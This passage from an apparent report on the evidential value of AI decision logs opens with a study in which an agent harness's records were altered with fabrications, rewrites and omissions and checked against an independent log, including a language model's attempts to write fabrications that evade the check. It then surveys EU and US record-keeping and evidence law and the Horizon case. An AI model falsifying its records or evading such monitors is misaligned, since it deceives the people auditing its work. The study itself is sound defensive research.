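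Each reader also had to label which of its quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words. All three overestimated that share, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

Comparing each record with an independent one worked far better. A separate process, which the harness could not write to, logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the programs started and the files changed. Software then compared the two records in both directions, looking for items missing from the harness's record and for items that appeared only there. For 84 new runs with a third company's model, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules of comparison before the runs began. The results were:

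| Type of alteration | Exposed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication (an added item) | 19 | 19 |
| Rewrite (a changed item) | 16 | 17 |
| Omission (a removed item) | 29 | 30 |
| All | 64 | 66 |

The comparison raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing items in 15 of them, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

An earlier test detected 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is harder to interpret because the researchers added exceptions after reading the records. The comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records with only the exceptions named beforehand, and one with the added exceptions. The later test is better evidence because its rules could not be adjusted to fit the results.

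The script that made these alterations was not designed to evade the rules. When the researchers gave a language model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that would pass, the original comparison caught 65 of 100. They fixed one line of the software after the first 50 attempts, and the fixed version caught all 50 in the next round.

These results come from fourteen coding tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. The study does not show how well the method would work for the many business processes that last for weeks and involve several companies.

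### Who can keep an independent record

The proof by Zhao and colleagues assumes a second writer that records accurately and is outside the audited party's control. Whether a real record meets this condition depends on who is being audited. In the email case, other teams in the same firm run the authorization server and the mail gateway. Their logs are independent if the question is whether the agent, or the team in charge of it, broke the policy. If an outsider accuses the firm itself, none of the three logs is independent, because they all belong to the firm.

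The independent log in the Hearsay study has the same weakness, because the company that runs the agent could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues therefore asked the model's provider for its stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched. But in later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

For application 4417, the company that supplies the document reader may have stored the request and the income figure it returned. The applicant still has the payslip and the refusal letter. These records cover only parts of the decision, but the lender cannot change any of them.

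*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes creating such records routinely. Each service that an agent calls would sign a receipt for the call, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. The agent and the company running it could not forge a receipt because they would not have the service's signing key. Figuera admits that services currently have no reason to issue receipts and that a service could collude with the company running the agent. The owner could also receive an incomplete set of valid receipts, because whoever answers searches of the public log could withhold some.

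Independent records also cost money. The one in the Hearsay study had to hold slightly more data than the harness's own record, but took up 2.78 times as much space in the form the researchers used. A company would also have to pay someone to investigate the mismatches. The independent record in the study delayed each model call by only about a millisecond.

The risk to privacy may be greater, because someone could steal or misuse the second copy of a payslip too. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record contain only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on who can see them and for how long. Beshane points out that storing a hash in place of the data does not hide a value that has few possibilities. If a record contained only the hash of the applicant's monthly income, someone could hash every whole number up to 20,000 and see which one matched.

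Even an accurate, independent record covers only the events that reach the person or system keeping it. The mail gateway's record can support the March claim only if the agent has no other way to send email. If a loan officer rejected an applicant by phone before the application reached the software, comparing the lender's log with its suppliers' records would not reveal the rejection.

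## Legal duties to keep and hand over records

An outsider can compare the lender's log with another record only if the lender still has the log and must hand it over. In the European Union, one set of rules covers which records a company must keep, and another covers when it must give them to someone suing it. The two sets are poorly coordinated, because a company may delete some of the evidence years before the deadline for suing.

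### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest record-keeping duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Credit assessment is an Annex III use, so the lender's system would be high-risk. Under the Act, a system's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses it. A lender that built its own scoring system would be both.

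Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must cover the system's version, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and relevant changes over the system's life. It must also include test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

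The lender's February report on two-column payslips would therefore belong in the file. It is less clear whether the waiver that allowed release without the employee check belongs there, because Annex IV requires an assessment of the human oversight a system needs but does not mention decisions to suspend that oversight. Keeping a document up to date also creates a risk that the current text no longer describes the system that refused application 4417. Neither Article 11 nor the article on retention expressly mentions superseded versions, so an investigator might have to work backwards from the list of changes.

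None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The regulation's stated reasons include delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the European Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

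Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully released at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, the duties apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Suppose the lender started using its system in the summer of 2027 and refused application 4417 on 3 March 2028. The Act would not have required a log of that refusal unless the lender had significantly changed the design since 2 December 2027. Its engineers had rewritten the document reader's prompt the week before the refusal, and the lender and the applicant could dispute whether that was a significant change.

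Where the duties do apply, Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system's release, along with its quality-management documents and its formal declaration that the system complies. The date of the disputed decision does not change this period. If the lender used a nine-year-old system to refuse someone, it would have to keep the documentation for only one more year.

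Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep these logs with the records required by financial services law, so a bank also has to check that law for the retention period.

Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. If the document reader runs on a vendor's servers, the lender need not keep the vendor's log of how it read the payslip. The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A careful lender would use that agreement to obtain the vendor's logs too.

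Article 18 requires the provider to keep this file available to national authorities, but it does not give the applicant a right to see it. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can ask for documents through the regulator that enforces the Act. The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises. It can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and order it to retain data and documents. But according to Cuatrecasas, the Office's exclusive supervision does not extend to systems used by financial institutions under sectoral rules. The applicant would have to use other rights, such as those in Article 86 of the AI Act and Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or go to court.

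### What a log has to contain

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to at least one of three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

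All three purposes concern supervision of the system. A log kept for these purposes may well help someone who wants to know about a single decision, but Article 12 does not mention that use.

The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The article specifies no fields for a credit system. The lender's entry for application 4417 has ten fields, including the threshold and "Human action: none", and the lender would have to work out which of them the three purposes require. Zhao and colleagues similarly criticize Article 12 for requiring logs without settling which records would prove a given claim.

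Standards are supposed to fill in the details. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Two standards on logging are in preparation. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 contains the technical specification, and the European prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. In June 2026 the international standard was a final draft and the European one had just gone out for comment. The catalogue entry for the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists publication for 30 May 2027, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the European version of the international standard for 14 June 2027. If those dates hold, companies will have about six months to apply the standards before the Annex III duties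 begin.

The European draft interprets traceability under Article 12 narrowly, as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version released and stayed within its intended purpose. For application 4417, that would mean checking that version 2.3 was running and was scoring loan applications. A log that allows both checks could still be useless to the applicant.

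The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so the system could log a missed employee review as an event. The draft also borrows a definition of integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so a buyer who reads that a vendor's logs have "integrity" under this standard should ask how the vendor established that they were complete.

### Disclosure in a product liability claim

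The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives some injured people access to a company's records. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defective product, even if they were careful. It covers products that a company first markets or puts into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 added the day itself. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no equivalent disclosure rule.

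The directive works through national laws, which member states must bring into force by 9 December 2026. With a few exceptions, they cannot make the rules stricter or more lenient. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company under EU case law.

The applicant would probably get nothing from this directive even in a country that was on time. It provides compensation for the following damage only:

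- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

A refused loan is not on the directive's list of damage, and the directive compensates financial losses only when they result from listed damage. It therefore would not compensate an applicant who lost a house purchase because of the refusal. The applicant could still sue under other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection, with whatever access to evidence those laws provide.

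In another invented case, an insulin pump that uses AI to calculate each dose gives its user a dangerous overdose. The user sues the manufacturer and presents enough facts and evidence, such as hospital records and a photograph of the pump's display, to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way, so handing over millions of log entries without explanation might not be enough.

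If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective. Without this rule, a manufacturer whose log proved the overdose might benefit from hiding it. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption with other evidence. The user must also prove the injury and that the defect caused it, but the court presumes the causal link if the pump is defective and the injury is typical of the defect.

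Disclosure may not be enough if the user cannot understand the evidence. The directive therefore adds a presumption for cases where proof remains excessively difficult, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The user must still show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. In the pump case, the user might be unable to explain how a learned model calculated the dose, but could show that three other pumps gave similar overdoses after the same update. The court would then presume the defect, the causal link or both, unless the manufacturer proved otherwise.

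The manufacturer's own records can help either side. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has excluded this defence. An internal test report that had found the defect would defeat that defence. The manufacturer normally cannot escape liability by proving that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from a software update under its control. The change history could therefore be as important as the tests before release.

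### Deleted logs and late claims

An injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release if the person has not sued by then. The limit is 25 years if the person could not sue in time because a personal injury was slow to appear.

Suppose that the manufacturer controls the pump's logs and keeps them for exactly six months, and that this particular pump was the first of its model:

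| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2029 | The manufacturer releases the pump |
| 10 March 2031 | The pump gives an overdose that causes lasting harm |
| 10 September 2031 | The manufacturer deletes the log |
| 10 January 2033 | A doctor traces the user's condition to the pump |
| 10 January 2036 | The three-year period for suing ends |
| 1 February 2039 | The ten-year limit on claims and the duty to keep documentation both end |

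By the time the user learns what happened, the log has been gone for sixteen months. The user still has three years to sue and can ask for the technical documentation. The documentation may show how often the model miscalculated doses in tests, but only the log could have shown what the model calculated on 10 March 2031. If the harm develops slowly and a 25-year limit applies, the documentation could be gone too.

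The presumption against a defendant that withholds evidence probably does not help the user here, because it applies only to evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a log that the manufacturer lawfully deleted in 2031 is no longer at its disposal. A manufacturer with a faulty product may therefore be safer in court if it deletes its logs as early as the law allows. A manufacturer with a sound product, however, would want the log to prove that the pump gave the right dose. A judge might also consider the missing log when deciding whether the user faced excessive difficulties. And if the pump was never able to keep the logs the AI Act requires, the user could argue that it broke a mandatory safety requirement, which is another ground for presuming a defect.

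The GDPR makes it hard to close the gap by keeping every log for 25 years, because it allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. Insulin doses are health data, which the GDPR protects especially strictly, and almost none of the pump's users will ever sue. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other law, including data-protection law, provides otherwise. The liability directive also leaves data-protection law unaffected.

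As a compromise, the manufacturer could delete most of the detailed log but keep a smaller record of the dose, the time and the software version. It could also freeze the full log as soon as someone complains, since the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims. Freezing would save the evidence about application 4417 if the complaint arrived in May, but it would not save the evidence for the pump user, who had no reason to complain until 2033.

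The draft European logging standard addresses this problem more directly. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the provider would have to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and its cause. This seems better than a fixed period because it depends on how long the harm takes to appear. But the provider would have to estimate that time in advance, and it has an interest in making the estimate short.

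### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A claimant may be unable to obtain a record even if it still exists. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and severely injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla and sought the data the car had recorded around the time of the collision.

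Tesla said it did not have this data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs' experts had copied the contents of the car's Autopilot computer and found the crash data there with the help of a hacker known as greentheonly. Traces on the computer also showed that the car had sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then removed its own copy. Tesla later found the data on its servers. Its lawyer told the newspaper that the company had not believed it had the data, and Tesla denied hiding it.

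On 1 August 2025, a jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver 67 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or grant a new trial, and Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026.

The jury heard much other evidence, so the verdict does not show how much the recovered data mattered. The plaintiffs had a legal right to the data long before they got it, but to use that right they had to rely on Tesla's account of what it held. They could challenge that account only because the damaged computer still existed and someone outside Tesla could read it. If the car had kept no trace of the upload, they might never have been able to show that the file existed. A presumption like the EU's would have had the same weakness, because a court cannot easily penalise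 a company for withholding a file unless someone can show that the file exists.

### The ChatGPT logs in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

In a second American case, the parties knew that the logs existed but fought over whether OpenAI could delete them and who could choose which ones to hand over. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. The newspaper and other news organisations wanted the logs of users' conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

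OpenAI normally deleted a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. The news organisations suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats, so that the remaining logs would understate the copying. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

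The next dispute was over how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations had first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that appeared to involve the plaintiffs' work, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample was irrelevant. In November, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing information that identified users. She reasoned that conversations without copied text could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Stein upheld this order in January 2026.

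The plaintiffs also had a good statistical reason to want the whole sample. If OpenAI had handed over only the conversations in which it found copying, the plaintiffs could have shown that copying happened, but not how common it was. They would also have had to trust OpenAI's search to find every case.

OpenAI could not withhold the logs in the end, but it had decided years earlier what the system recorded and how long it kept each conversation. The preservation order could only prevent future deletions, not recover chats that OpenAI had already erased. Users had the least control over these records. When one user asked to join the case to oppose the preservation order, Wang denied the request.

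## How courts admit and weigh computer records

A party that has obtained a log still has to persuade the court to admit it as evidence. Suppose that application 4417 had arisen in the United States and that the lender's refusal notice gave "insufficient income" as the reason. The applicant believes the software misread a payslip, and sues in a federal court. Three records are likely to matter:

- the log entry for 3 March
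- the report of 20 February, in which the document reader misread 14 of 200 two-column payslips
- a model card in which the reader's vendor states that it extracts 99 per cent of figures correctly.

Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can object that an opponent's record is irrelevant, has not been shown to be genuine, is hearsay, or depends on an unreliable method. These objections are separate, so showing that a log is genuine does not show that it is correct, and even an accurate test report can be hearsay.

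### Relevance and authentication

Relevance is rarely a problem. Under rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The report on the February test would probably meet this standard even though the test used prompt version 11 and version 12 read the applicant's payslip, because a fault in one version makes the same fault in the next more likely. The lender might have a stronger objection under rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Jurors might take a 7 per cent error rate as proof that the software misread the applicant's payslip.

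Authenticating an item of evidence means showing a court that it is what the party offering it says it is. Rule 901 sets a low standard, because the judge only has to find that a reasonable jury could accept the item as genuine. Testimony from someone who knows the item is usually enough, so one of the lender's engineers could testify that a printout came from the decision log. Under rule 901(b)(9), the party can instead describe the process or system behind the item and show that it "produces an accurate result".

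Since 2017, two rules have allowed a written certificate from a qualified person to replace the witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, so the lender's engineer could certify that the logging software works accurately. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, so a forensic examiner could certify that the copy in court has the same hash as the file on the server. A matching hash, like a valid hash chain, would not show that the original entry was true.

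These certificates suit the log better than the test report and the model card, which people wrote. The engineer who wrote the test report can identify it, and whoever downloaded the model card can testify where it came from. If the lender handed over the test report during the lawsuit, it would have trouble denying that the report was genuine.

### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that its contents are true. Courts distrust it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The federal rules define a statement as something a *person* asserts, so courts have generally held that purely machine-generated output is not hearsay. But if an employee had typed the applicant's income into the lender's system, that figure would be a person's statement even though it appeared in a log.

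It also matters who offers the record. A company cannot usually object on hearsay grounds when its opponent uses the words of its own employees against it, as long as they were writing about their work while it employed them. The three records would therefore fare differently:

| Record | Offered by the applicant | Offered by the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Probably not hearsay, since software wrote it | The same |
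| Test report | Admissible as the words of the lender's own employee | Hearsay, but probably within the business-records exception |
| Vendor's model card | Not hearsay if offered only to show what the lender had been told | Hearsay if offered to prove the 99 per cent, and the exception may not apply to a document written to promote a product |

The business-records exception, rule 803(6), rests on the idea that businesses need accurate records for their own purposes. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied its contents, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept it in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. The February report would qualify more easily if the lender tested every prompt this way than if an engineer ran the test once out of curiosity.

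The lender's incident review of 20 May is less likely to qualify for the exception. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use an account of a crash that its driver had given two days afterwards. The driver had since died. The Supreme Court held that the railway had produced the account mainly for litigation rather than for running trains. A court might take the same view of the lender's review, which was written after a complaint. The lender would have a better argument if its team reviewed every incident in the same way. The applicant could use the review against the lender without the exception, unless privilege protected it.

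Once the lender has met the conditions of rule 803(6), the applicant has to show that the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy. That can be difficult for someone who has never seen how the lender tests its software. A related rule, 803(7), lets a party use a missing entry in a regularly kept record as evidence that an event did not happen. If support staff normally logged every complaint about the reader, the lender could offer an empty log as evidence that nobody had complained, even if people had complained and the log had silently dropped the entries.

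### Reliability

Rule 702 governs expert testimony. Before an expert gives an opinion, the party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data
- it results from reliable principles and methods
- it reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

This is a higher standard than the one for authentication. The engineer probably wouldn't need to be an expert to testify to counting 14 wrong readings among 200 payslips. But a witness who concluded from that count that the reader probably misread the applicant's payslip would be giving an opinion covered by rule 702. An expert could rely on the vendor's model card, even if the card were inadmissible, as long as experts in the field would reasonably rely on such documents. The judge should then ask whether the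 vendor's test payslips resembled the lender's.

After a court admits a record, the jury decides how much weight it deserves. The lender can get its log admitted and still fail to persuade the jury that the income figure in it is right.

### Nineteen opinions on rule 901(b)(9)

Rule 901(b)(9) mixes authentication with reliability because it requires an accurate result as a sign of authenticity. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for its repeal for this reason. The reporter of the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agreed that the accuracy requirement was misplaced, but worried that courts might need the rule for simple machines such as electric scales.

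*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026), an essay in the Texas Law Review, tested this concern by searching two commercial databases for federal opinions that discussed authentication under the rule. The search found nineteen issued between 1 January 2020 and 1 April 2026. Almost all involved fairly complex devices, such as phones and computers, and none involved scales. The evidence was admissible, or potentially so, in twelve. The party offering the evidence used the rule to authenticate it in only two. In the others, the judge or the opposing party had usually raised the rule. Thirteen opinions also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge.

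Even a sample of nineteen shows that courts sometimes demand proof of accuracy at the authentication stage. One court rejected certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements because they did not address whether the system was accurate. But in a case about missing mail, an appeals court accepted location data from an Apple AirTag through a witness who did not know how the device worked internally. A lender that wanted to use its log as evidence would be wise to have the certificate cover accuracy.

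The sample cannot show how often courts admit computer records. Twelve out of nineteen is 63 per cent, but even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. The sample is also not random, because judges seldom write opinions about undisputed evidence. Lawyers may use rule 901(b)(9) every day without those uses appearing in the databases, and the essay acknowledges that its sample is bound to miss them. AI had reportedly helped to produce the evidence in only one of the nineteen cases, so the study offers little guidance on records about AI systems.

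### AI output as proof

The score of 0.61 in the lender's log could serve two purposes in court. The applicant might offer it to show that the software refused the loan after a narrow miss. The entry is then evidence of what the software did, and it can be useful even if 0.61 was a terrible estimate, which may be what the applicant is arguing. But if the lender offered the same score to prove that the applicant really was a poor risk, it would be using the model much as it might use a credit expert. The court would then need to know whether version 2.3 was reliable, and test reports and change histories would be evidence on that question.

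Rule 702 clearly applies if a human expert relies on the model, but it may not apply if the lender offers the score by itself or through an employee who, in the committee's words, merely "pressed the button". According to the abstract of a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no federal rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

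The committee responded by proposing a new rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied the standards of rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of simple scientific instruments. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee had approved publication by eight votes to one. The Department of Justice dissented because it thought rule 702 already covered the problem and the new rule addressed speculative future needs. Others objected that the rule could apply to location data and surveillance footage that courts admit routinely, or that it would require experts whom poorer parties could not afford.

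The committee rewrote the rule on 7 May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The redraft covers only "a product of artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. It keeps the four reliability requirements, and a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate.

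The explanatory note to the redraft would give engineering records a direct role. It tells judges to consider:

- whether the training data represented the relevant population
- whether the system had been validated in circumstances like those of the case
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output
- whether independent evaluators had tested it and could get access to it
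- whether the opponent had received enough information about how and why it works.

The note advises courts to reject evidence from a system in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. The party offering the evidence may overcome this objection by having an expert show how developers trained the system and producing good validation studies. A lender could therefore use good test records to get an unexplained score admitted.

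The rule would also reward good record-keeping only when a company wanted to rely on its own model in court. If a lender deleted its logs after thirty days and could no longer rerun the document reader, it might be unable to use the score as proof of credit risk. But the rule would not penalise the lender if the applicant needed the records instead.

Bellin instead proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them, and under this proposal they generally could not repeat an AI model's output either. Courts would then use the existing hearsay exceptions to separate good AI evidence from bad. The committee doubts that hearsay is the right framework, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The objection is fair, but courts already admit some hearsay without cross-examination,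 and Bellin's approach might still be useful for excluding casual reports of a chatbot's opinion.

In May, the committee held off on sending the redraft out for a new round of comments so that it could first consult technology experts at its autumn meeting, partly to find out whether any rule was necessary. The batch of proposed amendments released in August therefore includes only two evidence rules, 104 and 902, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027*. The Texas Law Review essay puts the earliest possible date for rule 707 at December 2029.

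The committee met in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes, which are convincing fabrications made with AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in the autumn that the judiciary's AI rules project was stuck in disagreement about burdens on lawyers and how to define AI, and described officials as "inching toward mothballing" it. Rule 707 is therefore still a draft, and its prospects look poor.

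A separate draft rule, 901(c), deals with fabricated evidence. It could apply to a forged log because its definition of AI-generated content includes text. A party alleging forgery would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely genuine than not. In a survey of federal judges that Brinsa describes, only 15 of the 931 who responded said that a party in one of their cases had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake.

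### The Post Office Horizon case

English law shows what can go wrong when courts trust computer records too readily. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to make a computer-produced document inadmissible as evidence of its contents unless the party relying on it could show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate.

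In 1997 the Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms, advised repealing the section without replacement. It thought the section did little to expose errors and was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex. Parliament repealed it in 1999. From 2000, courts instead presumed that a computer had been operating correctly, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence has to prove that the software was working.

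At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters run most Post Office branches, and they had to cover many losses with their own money. When Horizon showed that a branch should have had more cash than it did, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster of theft or false accounting. Over the following years, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon. The Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of the prosecutions.

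Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, blamed the Horizon accounting software for the shortfall in her accounts. In autumn 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that made a branch's accounts appear to balance when they did not. They wrote in their notes that there was a "potential impact upon ongoing legal cases" if the problem became widely known. Misra's lawyers did not get these notes. A jury convicted her that October, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

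To rebut the presumption, subpostmasters needed evidence of faults, and most of it was in Fujitsu's internal records. A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates obtained much of it in a civil case against the Post Office. Fujitsu's Known Error Log and its tickets, called PEAKs, were especially important in the Horizon Issues trial of 2019. The log described recurring faults and how support staff should deal with them, while the PEAKs recorded how engineers had investigated individual problems. The Post Office had at first resisted disclosing the log.

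Engineers had written these records with no lawsuit in mind. In one 2006 ticket, an engineer noted that a fault had "been around for years" and affected several branches most weeks. The claimants' expert could trace such faults through the tickets and compare them with the Post Office's assurances that Horizon was robust.

One fault in Horizon shows why an unaltered transaction log would not have been enough. In 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, transferred £8,000 in cash to another branch. The screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed "enter" several times. Horizon recorded four transfers, leaving an apparent shortfall of £24,000. The log accurately recorded what the software had done, even though she had transferred only £8,000.

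The trial also established that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the older version of Horizon, some of these changes could look as if the subpostmaster had made them, so the user name on an entry was weaker evidence of who had made it than it seemed.

Mr Justice Fraser found in his judgment of 16 December 2019 that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls on numerous occasions. He based these findings on error logs and tickets, as well as testimony from experts and a former Fujitsu engineer. Without the logs and tickets, the claimants would have had great difficulty showing that the same faults had occurred in many branches.

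In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had not properly investigated Horizon or disclosed what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more by legislation in 2024. Other prosecutions are still under review. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

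### Whether to change the presumption

The Ministry of Justice has attributed the Horizon convictions to failures of disclosure. The Court of Appeal's reasons support this view, since prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that could help the defence, and the Post Office broke it.

Critics reply that the presumption made those failures much more damaging. A defendant who suspects a bug may not know that an error log exists, let alone which entry to ask for, and under the presumption a prosecutor can win without examining that log. If prosecutors had to show the software was reliable, they would at least have to find out about its known faults.

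Restoring section 69 might not have helped much. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly, so the section did not necessarily require a computer expert. Fujitsu employees also kept using almost the same wording as the section in witness statements long after its repeal. They assured courts that the system had been operating properly, and the courts had little means of discovering otherwise.

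The barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a more demanding procedure in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021). The party relying on a computer system would first disclose the system's known errors, any relevant audits and how the system was managed. If that material was missing or revealed serious problems, the party would have to prove that the evidence was reliable. This would address the subpostmasters' problem better than a signed assurance, because a defendant would get the error log without having to guess that it existed.

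The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. It was worried about overburdening the courts, because computer evidence appears in many prosecutions, including large numbers of driving cases. It therefore suggested that any reform should cover evidence "generated by software", including accounting programs and AI, but not material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. This boundary is hard to draw, since a breathalyser also uses software to turn a sensor's signal into an alcohol reading.

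The consultation closed on 15 April 2025, and the government promised to publish a summary of the responses. In 2026 its website still listed the consultation as closed, with no outcome. The proposals concern only criminal proceedings, so they would not help an applicant who challenged the lender's log in an English civil court.

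## What explanation duties ask for that the records do not contain

A court could admit the lender's log and believe every entry, yet still not know why version 2.3 gave application 4417 a score of 0.61. Several laws nevertheless entitle people to an explanation of such decisions. Their requirements vary, and engineering records meet some of them much better than others.

### What the law requires

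In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a decision about them based solely on automated processing and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The log entry "Human action: none" is therefore good evidence that the applicant has this right.

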